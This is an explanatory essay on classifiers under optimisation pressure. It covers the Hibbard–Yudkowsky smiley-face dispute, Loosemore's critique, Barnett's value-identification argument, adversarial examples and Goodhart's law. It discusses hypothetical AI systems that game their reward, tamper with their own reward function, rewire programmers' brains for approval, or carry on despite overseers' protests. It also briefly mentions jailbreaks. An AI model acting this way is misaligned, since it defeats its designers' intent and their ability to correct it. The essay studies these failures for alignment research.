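# Do highly capable classifiers resist adversarial inputs and distributional shift under optimisation pressure?

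## Classifiers, optimisers and the dispute over smiling faces

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, and gives it a label or a score for belonging to a class. Spam filters and programs that look for tumours in scans are classifiers. In a broad sense, the term also covers programs that grade other AI systems' answers. Many classifiers are now very accurate on the kinds of input their makers test them on. A long-standing question in AI safety is whether they remain accurate when a second system, an optimiser, searches for the input that gets the highest score.

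An early form of the question comes from a dispute between Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which studied the risks of advanced AI. They disagreed about whether a superintelligent machine built to value human smiles would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them.

### What a classifier learns and what a test measures

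Most modern classifiers learn from examples. In supervised learning, people collect inputs and give each one an intended label, the label they want the classifier to produce. A training program then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on most or all of the examples. The examples come from a particular source, such as one hospital's scanner or a few million web pages, and the process that produced them is called the training distribution.

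A match with the training examples proves little, because a classifier could in effect memorise them. Developers therefore hold back part of the data and count, after training, how many of the held-back examples the classifier gets right. This share is the test accuracy. If D is the training distribution, f(x) the label that the classifier gives to input x, and y(x) the intended label, test accuracy estimates

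P( f(x) = y(x) ), for x drawn at random from D.

Accuracy is an average over D, so each kind of input counts only as often as D produces it. If a certain kind of picture turns up once in a million draws, a classifier that gets every such picture wrong loses 0.0001 of a percentage point. If D never produces that kind of picture, the classifier loses nothing, and no test on held-out examples from D will reveal the fault, however large the test is.

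In ordinary use this may not matter much, because inputs aren't chosen for their scores. An optimiser, however, searches for inputs that score highly. Optimisation pressure is the strength of that selection. Keeping the best-scoring of ten candidates applies a little pressure, and keeping the best of a million applies much more. If a classifier is wrong about one typical input in 10,000, about one in a thousand batches of ten candidates will contain a mistake, while a batch of a million will contain about a hundred mistakes. The optimiser will select one of those mistakes if it scores higher than all the good candidates.

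An optimiser with access to the classifier's internal numbers does not need to draw candidates. It can follow a gradient instead, which means working out whether a lighter or darker shade of each pixel in an image would raise the score, shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that would, and repeating. The natural measure of pressure is then how far the image has moved from its starting point, and the result can be an image that no camera would have taken.

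### Hibbard's proposal and the molecular smiley-faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) asked how to make machines safe when they are far more intelligent than people. He rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a machine would search them for loopholes as a clever lawyer does. He argued that learning needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, and that emotions play this part in humans. He therefore proposed that designers give machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, in two steps. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines to reward or punish them, which would make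 a trained and frozen classifier the target of a powerful optimiser.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. He warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because the machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also wanted machines to learn to predict future happiness and measures such as health and wealth, and to use these predictions as values.

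In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that used Hibbard's passage as his example of a technical failure. He paired it with a story in which US Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly labels another 100 photographs held back from training, but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The story may never have happened. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the argument, Yudkowsky (2012) notes that he could not find a first-hand report, so the story illustrates what a test score leaves out but is not evidence.

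The chapter then described a hypothetical network trained to separate smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network might put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class as a smiling human. If it did, and a machine able to rearrange matter at will took the network's output as its goal, the easiest way to get a high score might be to cover the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley-faces.

Hibbard (2006) replied on 5 June in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*. He objected that he had never proposed neural networks like the Army's, and that he had moved beyond hard-wired recognition in a 2004 paper. He also wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will be feasible to build recognisers that "exceed the recognition accuracy of current humans" and will certainly not be fooled by molecular smiley-faces. *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard's (2006) web page on the exchange,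 adds that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to recognise a face.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied to the complaint about neural networks the next day. He argued that the Army could have got the same result with a network the size of a galaxy, because the result looks foolish only when compared with what the programmers wanted. He also described how this mismatch would arise. Early on, the machine is too weak to make molecular smiley-faces, so people never see one to label "not a smile". Once it can make them, it is too powerful for people to correct it by frowning.

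In his next message, of 7 June, Hibbard (2006) rejected hard-wiring outright. His newer design had two layers. One process would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and those people's agreement would continually reinforce it. Another would learn how to act, and its reward would be happiness as recognised by the first. Hibbard wrote that if Yudkowsky could not show in general that such systems fail, he should at least pick a strong example, in which the machine recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any person does. Yudkowsky thought that both designs had the same problem, and on 12 June he tried to say exactly what it was.

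### Two labellings that agree on every training example

In his reply, Yudkowsky (2006) used a pair of small imaginary datasets. His essay *Magical Categories* (2008), which restated his side of the dispute, gives the following, slightly different version.

The training data hold eleven labelled pictures. The trainers mark three smiles as positive and eight other pictures (four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car) as negative. The machine learns from these and grows into a superintelligence. It then meets eleven new, unlabelled things, including two galaxies, two nanofactories (machines that build objects atom by atom) and two molecular smiley-faces. The old labels can be extended to the new things in more than one way.

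| Input | In the training data? | Intended labelling | Rival labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Yes | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | Yes | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| One new smile | No | Smile | Smile |
| Two new frowns, two new cats | No | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Two galaxies, two nanofactories | No | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Two molecular smiley-faces | No | Not a smile | Smile |

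The two labellings agree on all eleven training pictures and on nine of the eleven new inputs, differing only on the smiley-faces. The training data does not favour either labelling, and both would score perfectly on held-back pictures of the same kind. Novelty alone does not cause the disagreement, because both labellings classify the galaxies correctly even though galaxies are as new to the machine as smiley-faces. The labellings disagree when an input shares some features with the positive examples but lacks the one that people cared about, in this case a living face.

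With eleven new inputs and two possible labels for each, 2,048 labellings fit the training data equally well. Real cases involve far more. *Magical Categories* points out that a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The number of ways to divide those images into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. No training set could narrow this down without the learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend examples in some ways and not in others. People have such biases too, but they also have purposes. Yudkowsky remarks that a person sorting artworks might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. The intended label of a painted face depends on what somebody wants the label for, and the image doesn't contain that information.

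The example proves that a classifier can have a perfect record in training and testing and still draw the wrong boundary. It does not prove that any actual learner would do so, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it does. He writes that the labelling a machine arrives at depends on how it performs induction. That leaves room for Hibbard's best answer, which he gave on 15 June. Hibbard (2006) argued that people broadly agree about how to classify things, and that almost all of them agree that a molecular smiley-face is not a human being. He concluded that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn this consensus, including the parts the original examples left out.

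This is a serious reply, because the consensus supplies information that the eleven pictures lack. Hibbard also observed, correctly, that even simple networks can be trained to separate smiley-faces from faces. But somebody has to think of the smiley-face first, or the machine has to ask about it before it acts. The reward for agreement is also another score for the machine to optimise. *Magical Categories* objects that a powerful machine might mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes, without involving the actual programmers. Neither man had experimental evidence. Their emails exchange predictions about machines that did not exist, and on the evidence available in 2006, a neutral reader could have sided with either man about which boundary a very capable learner would find.

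Hibbard had described a machine that would "recognize" emotions as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky proposed "classify in the same way humans do" as the better wording, and Hibbard agreed. The original wording makes accuracy sound like a single quantity, but accuracy is always measured on a certain set of inputs against a certain standard of correctness. Superhuman accuracy in the usual sense would not have settled the dispute, because a recogniser could beat every human at reading photographs of faces and still follow the rival labelling in the table.

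### A wrong boundary and a wrong target

Near its end, *Magical Categories* makes a second point that readers easily confuse with the one about datasets. Suppose Hibbard succeeds completely, and the machine learns a concept that covers every human facial expression he would call a smile and nothing else. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design seems to work. Once it is strong enough, it can take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies.

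The classifier is correct to accept a face wired into a smile, because it is a human face with a smile on it. The mistake was choosing to maximise smiles, and even a perfect classifier would not prevent the resulting disaster. In the smiley-face case, the classifier accepts something that its makers would have labelled negative, and a better boundary would remove that particular failure. So only the smiley-face case bears on whether capable classifiers resist optimisation.

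Whether a failure counts as one of accuracy depends on the intended label. Hibbard wanted the machine to value happiness, and he listed voices and body language along with faces as signs of it. If the class is "happy person", then a face wired into a smile is a false positive, an input that the classifier accepts though its intended label is negative. A recogniser that took in more of the person might reject it, which would make Yudkowsky's wired faces a question of accuracy again. But the distinction still holds under this label, because a machine could fail even with perfect accuracy. In an example from Hibbard's own column, a machine that measured everyone's happiness without error could still maximise the average by letting unhappy people die.

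In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls the choice of a wrong goal a "philosophical failure" and a system that does not do what its builders think it does a "technical failure". Colin Allen, in the accompanying commentary, thought this distinction no more useful to an engineer than "buy low, sell high" is to an investor. That seems fair as a criticism of the distinction as guidance for building systems. It still helps in sorting claims about classifiers, because evidence that recognition is improving bears on technical failures but not on the choice of goal.

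The two sides kept much the same positions afterwards. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard held that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of Yudkowsky's institute, agreed that it would be able to, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard's later work does address part of the other side's concern. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) discusses machines that corrupt the source of their own rewards, and proposes that a machine should judge outcomes at one time from the standpoint of humans at a different time. If the machine judges future outcomes from the standpoint of present humans, it gains nothing by altering people later so that they approve.

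The idea of learning from data what makes people happy has also lasted. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) presents datasets for predicting people's emotional responses to videos, and recommends these predictions over clicks or watch time as proxies (measurable stand-ins) for what people want. It warns that powerful optimisers may erode wellbeing if they maximise inadequate proxies. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the dispute and connects it with reward hacking, in which an AI system collects its reward without doing what its designers intended.

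### Three claims inside one question

Hibbard and Yudkowsky often seem to be arguing about different things because their question combines three logically independent claims.

The least controversial is that greater capability reduces errors on typical inputs. Both men took it for granted, and test accuracy measures it directly.

The claim that errors remain within the optimiser's reach is a separate one. The two datasets show that a clean test record cannot rule such errors out, but not how common they are in any real classifier. Even if the classifier has the smiley-face error, a machine that can earn smiles only by being pleasant to people will never reach it.

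The remaining claim is that the optimiser will select those errors over the inputs its designers hoped for. This requires a wrongly accepted input to score higher than the good ones, or to score about the same and be easier to produce. Yudkowsky's smiley-faces meet this condition because he stipulated that they are tiny and that each one counts as a smile. Whether the mistakes of real classifiers meet it is a question for statistics and experiment. A recogniser could keep making a few errors indefinitely without doing harm if they always scored below genuine examples.

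## Telling things apart and drawing the intended boundary

The simplest objection to the smiley-face scenario is Hibbard's. He argues that it is contradictory, because a machine able to control the galaxy could surely distinguish a tiny smiley-face from a human face. The objection succeeds if the scenario requires a machine that cannot distinguish them. Whether it does depends on whether "distinguish" means telling the two apart or drawing the intended boundary between them.

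### Discrimination and classification

Discrimination is the ability to represent two inputs as different. Classification as intended is the ability to give each input the label the designers want. *Magical Categories* illustrates the difference with the tank photographs. A program can discriminate between a picture of a camouflaged tank and a picture of an empty forest by checking pixel by pixel whether they are identical. This works for any two pictures and takes no intelligence, but it does not show which picture contains the tank.

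Suppose that a classifier turns each input x into an internal description r(x), and then computes a label g(r(x)) from that description. Let h be a smiling human face and s a molecular smiley-face. The two abilities are then:

- discrimination: r(h) ≠ r(s)
- classification as intended: g(r(h)) = "smile" and g(r(s)) = "not a smile"

To classify h and s as intended, a system must tell them apart, because g must return the same label for identical descriptions. Telling them apart is not sufficient, however, since their descriptions may differ in many ways while g returns "smile" for both.

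Classifying means giving one label to things that differ, so a classifier can normally give the same label to things it can tell apart. A good smile recogniser accepts old and young faces, in sunlight and in shade, and its internal representations may well record these differences. Its designers want it to ignore age and lighting, but not the absence of a living person. A more capable recogniser will detect more differences, but somebody or something still has to determine which of them should change the label.

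Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a subtler version of the objection in the comments under *Magical Categories*. He agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but thought the key to intelligence might be the ability to form reliable deep abstractions. Another commenter, bouilhet, concluded that a machine that couldn't tell smiley faces from happy people would fail in many other ways long before it made this error.

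That seems right about what a powerful machine must understand, but one object can fall under several deep abstractions. An apple is a fruit, a product of natural selection and an item of trade, and a machine with all three concepts would still need to know which one its designers meant. "Depiction of a smile" is also a sound abstraction, and a historian of cartoons would need it.

Discrimination can help, because a machine that detects that smiley-faces are unlike anything in its training data could stop and ask a person. Some classifiers can give a third answer, besides yes and no, for such inputs, but the designers must still build the machine to stop when the classifier gives that answer. The method fails when the machine's internal description of an input omits the feature that matters. For example, a machine that represents only shapes will not detect an odd colour.

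### Three places for recognition in one machine

The charge of contradiction treats the machine as having a single power of recognition, good or bad. In the design that Hibbard proposed in 2001, recognition can sit in three places. A simple machine of this type chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w | a) × S(w), summed over the possible outcomes w.

P(w | a) is the machine's estimate of how likely action a is to lead to outcome w, and it contains what the machine knows about the world. S(w) is the score that outcome w gets from a smile recogniser, which the engineers trained and then froze. The judgement the machine acts on is the whole rule, which picks the winning action. In this design, the rule takes its standard of success from S alone.

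Suppose that one plan would produce a billion real smiles and another 10^30 molecular smiley-faces, and that S gives one point for each. A machine that predicts perfectly can predict that everybody alive would be horrified by the smiley-faces, and it can distinguish them from human faces without error. Both abilities belong to P. The machine still chooses the smiley-faces, because S gives that plan 10^30 points and the other only a billion.

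So the scenario can happen even if the machine can tell smiley-faces from people, as long as its score accepts smiley-faces. Hibbard's own reply to Yudkowsky supplies the premise for this. He defended reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separate, a machine can have a crude motive and still have excellent means of achieving it.

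Greater capability affects the three places differently. It clearly improves the machine's knowledge of the world, since a machine that predicts badly will fail at most things it tries. Hibbard and bouilhet's argument is well supported on this point.

A frozen recogniser's score does not become more accurate as the machine around it improves. The machine's better knowledge may even make matters worse by helping it find where the recogniser errs. Engineers could freeze a more capable recogniser in the first place, which would remove some errors, perhaps including this one, but not necessarily those that a powerful search finds.

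Whether better understanding improves the judgement that the machine acts on depends on the design. It leads to better actions if the machine consults its current understanding of what people want before it acts, but if the machine consults only S, that understanding has no effect on what it aims for. Hibbard later tried to connect the machine's understanding to its aims with a two-layer design, in which human agreement keeps correcting the recogniser.

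### Loosemore's case for incoherence

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, made the fullest version of the charge of contradiction in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The "Nanny" comes from a magazine article in which Gary Marcus imagined a machine that maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore called Yudkowsky's scenario the Smiley Tiling Berserker and found Hibbard's reaction to it reasonable. He argued that all such scenarios are logically incoherent.

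Loosemore begins by asking why the decision should rest on the score alone. Another part of the program, which he calls checking code, could compare the machine's motives with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and liked the idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that must check with its programmers before acting would have to break that rule to rewire anybody.

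He is right about the machine he describes, which has to ask before it acts and would violate that constraint by rewiring people without asking. Yudkowsky was describing a different machine, one that maximises the programmers' satisfaction and can raise its score by rewiring people. The outcome depends on which of these instructions the designers manage to write. Even the constraint requires the machine to recognise an honest question and freely given consent, so a smaller version of the boundary problem remains.

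In his main argument, Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the Nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, that the drip conflicts with their intentions, and that this conflict is a perfect example of a design error. He writes that the scenario still works only if the machine replies "I don't care."

He thinks that reply rests on a hidden assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, once the machine has reached a conclusion, no contrary evidence can make it doubt its reasoning. Yet a superintelligent machine would know that many of its concepts are unclear, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that it cuts its searches short for lack of resources. The doctrine would therefore require it to act as if it were infallible while accepting that it is not.

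Loosemore traces the doctrine to a style of design he calls Canonical Logical AI, in which a system stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and maximises expected utility. His alternative, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, consists of many small elements that keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. Its motives would depend on a lot of context, so no single badly written goal could ruin them. Loosemore counts no working logical system near human level, but he counts about seven billion people as working examples of the swarm type.

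Loosemore also predicts that a logical AI would notice the flaw in its own design and rebuild itself as a swarm, so that even the worst-designed one would never become a Berserker. In an online version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that the change would make the machine less unstable and "(probably) safer".

### Knowing what people meant and acting on it

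The standard reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute is now called, is the title of a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who worked there: "The genie knows, but doesn't care." *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a response to Loosemore's paper, applies this reply to the Nanny. On this account, the machine listens to the protests, updates its beliefs and correctly concludes that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody programmed it to do what they want, so it doesn't have to consider itself infallible.

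Much of the disagreement comes from the word "mistake". If a machine wrongly believes that dopamine causes pleasure, and knows that it is fallible, it should welcome evidence against that belief. But a machine can have a goal its makers didn't intend without holding any false belief. It can learn from the protest what the programmers want, but the protest doesn't show that the drip would produce less of whatever S counts. In the formula, the protest changes P but not S. Bensinger's reply therefore defeats Loosemore's charge of incoherence when the machine's score is frozen.

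Loosemore's argument is stronger against a machine whose goal is a sentence. "Maximise human happiness" needs interpreting, and an interpretation is a belief that can be wrong. The programmers are the best available source on what they meant. It would be very strange for a machine to use all its knowledge to understand every sentence except that one. Loosemore's remark that a machine would know how unclear its own concepts are is persuasive here.

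A commenter called TheAncientGeek made the point more generally in an exchange with Bensinger under *Magical Categories*. He argued that the danger comes from separating the utility function (the score) from the machine's growing knowledge, and that in a more natural design the machine's moral understanding would improve along with everything else. Bensinger answered that changing goals are harder to predict. He added that people can reward a machine for getting better at arithmetic because they already know the right answers, but have no reliable test of morality for steering a changing goal.

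Neither man had a working system, but there is some indirect evidence on Loosemore's forecast of self-repair. *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes MIRI's technical agenda, which observes that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not start to abhor contraceptives. Many of the seven billion minds that Loosemore offers as models therefore understand the process that made them and feel no duty to serve it. The comparison is loose, because natural selection intends nothing and did not equip anyone with checking code, but it does show that a mind can discover such a mismatch without wanting to repair it.

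### Language models and the value of an outcome

Bensinger's reply also depends on the order of events. In another passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger says that programmers must write an early machine's goal while they understand human values imperfectly, and that this imperfect understanding will still drive the machine's actions once it is clever enough to understand those values fully. By then it is too late to use the machine's understanding to write a better goal.

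Language models acquired a good grasp of everyday human concepts while they were still weak at many other tasks, and people can question them about these concepts. One reader of Yudkowsky's work asked a language model about the smiley case, and it gave the answer Hibbard would have wanted.

Matthew Barnett used this development to make an argument about what MIRI called value identification, which he describes as the problem of specifying a function that reflects human values and "can be optimized safely". He does not say that MIRI expected advanced machines to misunderstand people. A machine that merely understands human values does not provide a function of this kind, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4, the OpenAI model he based his case on, answers openly. He judged that it could separate good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an average person, and he expected people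 would soon be able to use a successor's answers as an adequate "human value function".

Barnett concludes that MIRI portrayed this part of the problem as harder than it has proved to be. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. In his view, it is hard to get a complicated concept into a machine's preferences, but not into its predictions. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said in his post that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking such prediction would be hard.

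Some of the text supports Barnett's account of the history. *Magical Categories* says that the real problem is "one of communication", of transmitting boundaries such as "good" that no training data can fully mark out. This treats the boundary as difficult even before asking whether the machine cares about it. The essay also mocks the hope that a neural network could absorb a set of won and lost chess games and then generate winning play. Some readers now reply that such hopes were justified, since networks trained on chess games can play and the leading chess program, Stockfish, uses a neural network to evaluate positions. They add that the enormous number of possible labellings never mattered much, because in practice networks learn labellings close to human ones.

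This is a fair criticism of the essay's pessimism about learning, but chess is a favourable case. Stockfish also searches through future moves, and the rules determine who has won, so if the network overrates a position, an eventual loss exposes the error. We have no comparable way to check whether something is "good".

The smiley question is also a weaker test than it was in 2006. People have since discussed molecular smiley-faces online for years, so a language model may well have read that they are a bad outcome. A correct answer is still worth something, and current models would probably also handle variants that nobody has written about. But when a person asks about a known trap, the person has already done the work of finding it. A search puts the question for inputs that nobody has thought of, and it keeps whichever one gets the highest score. (AI judges can fail under such a search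 even when they do well on ordinary questions.)

Barnett's definition, a function that can be optimised safely, covers this harder case, but his evidence concerns only the ordinary one. He argues that demanding better than human moral judgement is unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's original request, which was to capture an ordinary person's judgements. This answers the demand for a wiser judge but not the demand for one whose errors an optimiser cannot exploit, which an average person's judgement might also fail to meet.

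One commenter objected that a program could also "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers what is good. Such a program would be very short, but nobody would call it a solution. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system's own reasoning and examine every decision. This is an advantage if the designers make the system act on the model's conclusions. It connects the machine's knowledge more closely to the judgement it acts on, a connection the simple maximiser lacks.

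Both sides have made concessions. Barnett grants that value identification is not completely solved, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, whom he quotes, admits that neither of them expected AI to become this skilled with language before it could match people in general science. Yudkowsky considers the rise of language models slightly good news, because human sentences might become central to a machine's thinking, but he thinks the opacity of deep learning far outweighs this.

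Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, conceded more than most of Barnett's critics by accepting that current language models do care about human preferences. He doubted whether this would last when a system runs for a long time under much greater optimisation pressure. He said he would revise his view if developers could build, without adding input or output filters, a language model that nobody can jailbreak, that is, trick into breaking its rules with a specially written prompt.

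## Ordinary error, distributional shift, adversarial examples and proxy failure

Researchers use four terms for classification failures: ordinary error, distributional shift, adversarial example and proxy failure. Three questions help distinguish them: who or what chose the input, how far it lies from the training distribution, and whether the choice depended on the classifier's score. For example, a spam filter that loses one good email in a thousand makes its mistakes on whatever happens to arrive, while a jailbreak is an input that somebody searched for. Because these failures come about differently, evidence about one may have little bearing on the other.

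### Errors that nobody searched for

A classifier makes an ordinary error when it mislabels an input x drawn at random from the training distribution D. In symbols, f(x) ≠ y(x), where f(x) is the classifier's label and y(x) is the intended one.

Distributional shift means that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from a different process, Q. The shift is a change of circumstances, not an error. A classifier may perform just as well after it, but the test score no longer guarantees this. *Magical Categories* stresses that even a slight difference in context removes the statistical guarantee that past success will continue.

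Suppose a smile recogniser misclassifies 0.1% of daylight photographs and 50% of night photographs. If night photographs make up 1% of D, its overall error rate is about 0.6%. In a place where they make up 40% of the inputs, its overall error rate is about 20%, even though its error rate on each kind of photograph is unchanged.

### Adversarial examples in the narrow and the wide sense

The standard formal definition starts from an image x that has a known correct label. An adversarial example is a slightly altered image x + δ that satisfies two conditions:

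f(x + δ) ≠ y(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The altered image gets a wrong label, and the size of the change, ‖δ‖, stays within a small limit ε. A common measure of size is the largest change to any one colour value in the image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this measure with a limit of 8/255 for small colour photographs, so each colour value can change by at most eight of the 255 steps from darkest to brightest. People often cannot see such a change.

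Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under every permitted change an attacker tries. An attack may miss changes that would cause errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound. One ordinary network in the study labelled 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

An attacker usually finds δ by maximising the classifier's loss, which grows as the output moves away from the correct label. If the limit ε is small enough, the change can't turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so researchers still know the correct label and can mark the answer wrong without having anyone check the picture.

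Real attackers seldom keep to the limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used these rules, but could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker needed an undetectable change. Somebody who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video until the copyright filter misses it, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers make images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

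Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. It had withstood every known attack within its limit, but it failed on every image when they altered only the background and left the digits legible. Another attack drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the network and typically found an error within about six tries.

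They therefore prefer a wider definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whatever it looks like. The narrow definition excludes the case that Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about, because a molecular smiley-face is not a slightly altered photograph of a person. An optimiser has even fewer constraints than an attacker, because it doesn't have to be aiming for a mistake. For questions about optimisers, a still wider definition is useful, covering any input that the classifier gets wrong and that a search found by using the classifier or a copy of it.

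Gilmer and colleagues explain that a procedure that ignores the classifier produces a fixed distribution of inputs. However difficult those inputs are, the defender can collect samples, label them and train on them. When the procedure depends on the classifier, retraining the classifier changes the inputs, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Proxy failure concerns the link between a score and the thing it stands for. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, and "Goodhart's law" is now applied far outside monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal, G, and its proxy, M, to collapse. Their simplest optimiser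 accepts every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold c. They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect.

The *regressional* kind arises from noise alone. Suppose M = G + noise, where G is how broadly a person is smiling and M is a recogniser's score. The top-scoring photograph in a million probably shows a broad smile, but noise probably also raised its score, so the smile will be less broad than the score suggests. This effect occurs with every inexact proxy. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that it is also the mildest kind, because the option with the highest score is still the best choice if nothing else is wrong. A second proxy with independent errors can then give a fair estimate of that option's value.

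*Extremal* effects occur when very high scores come from conditions unlike those where people checked the proxy. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A learned rule may be too simple, as when a smile recogniser relies on the curve of the mouth and so works on photographs but fails on drawings. Or the relationship between the proxy and what it stands for may change past some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure.

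*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a first version of the taxonomy, gives a small numerical example. Let the proxy U be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely, and let the goal V equal U, except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The proxy equals the goal in 1,000 of 1,001 cases, but an optimiser that picks the highest U will choose 1,000, where V is 0, its lowest possible value.

A *causal* effect appears only when somebody intervenes in a way that improves the proxy without improving the goal. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a lesion that worries them. According to press coverage cited in the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, one skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Removing the ruler would lower the score and leave the patient just as ill. The score is still useful for sorting existing photographs,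 because lesions photographed without a ruler really are less likely to be malignant.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives no good AI example of causal Goodhart. A later post, *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, puts tampering in this category. In its example, a program meant to deliver diamonds changes its own reward function to reward rocks as well.

In the *adversarial* kind, a second agent with a different goal exploits the proxy. Spammers misspell the words that a filter associates with spam, so their messages pass as harmless. The owner of a proxy can create such an agent by paying for high scores. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it.

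*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and notes that it refers to agents while the other kinds refer to statistics. *Classifying specification problems* similarly observes that an adversary can exploit any of the other three effects. The objection has force, because the term identifies who is searching but not what goes wrong with the proxy.

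### How the notions fit together

The four Goodhart effects correspond only roughly to ordinary error, distributional shift and adversarial examples. A regressional effect can arise from ordinary errors alone, once something selects inputs by their scores. An extremal effect involves a distributional shift caused by the optimiser. The adversarial effect covers adversarial examples in the usual sense, where an attacker searches for the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues treat robustness to such attacks as an instance of Goodhart's law.

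Causal effects are harder to place in these categories. Photographs with the rulers removed are a distributional shift, and a search that removes the rulers to lower the score produces adversarial examples in the wide sense. But a program that overwrites its score has not fooled any classifier, because the classifier did not produce the new score. Proxy failure also includes cases in which every label is correct, such as Yudkowsky's example of faces wired into smiles that are real but worthless.

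| Notion | Who or what chose the input? | How far from the training distribution? | Did the choice depend on the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Chance, through the process that produced the training data | No distance: it is a random draw | No |
| Distributional shift | Any process that differs from that one | Any distance above zero | Not necessarily |
| Adversarial example | An attacker or an optimiser | Any distance | Yes |
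| Proxy failure | Whatever optimises the proxy | Any distance | Yes |

The last two rows describe different kinds of thing, although they look alike. An adversarial example is a single input, while proxy failure is a change in how well a score tracks a goal across everything the optimiser selects.

### The tank detector

In the tank story, the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Nobody used the network's score to choose the Pentagon's photographs, so this is a case of distributional shift without an optimiser.

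It also shows that pictures can be far from the training distribution without looking odd. A person looking through both sets might have noticed nothing unusual in any single photograph. The two sets differed in how features occurred together, since clouds accompanied tanks in the researchers' photographs but not in the Pentagon's.

The story is probably false. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from 1992 onwards and finds no first-hand source for any of them. The versions differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, whether there were a hundred photographs or thousands, and whether the network had learned clouds, shadows or differences in film development. In some versions, the network fails on held-back photographs from the same collection, which would point to memorisation rather than distributional shift. A 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus already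 calls the story a "legend".

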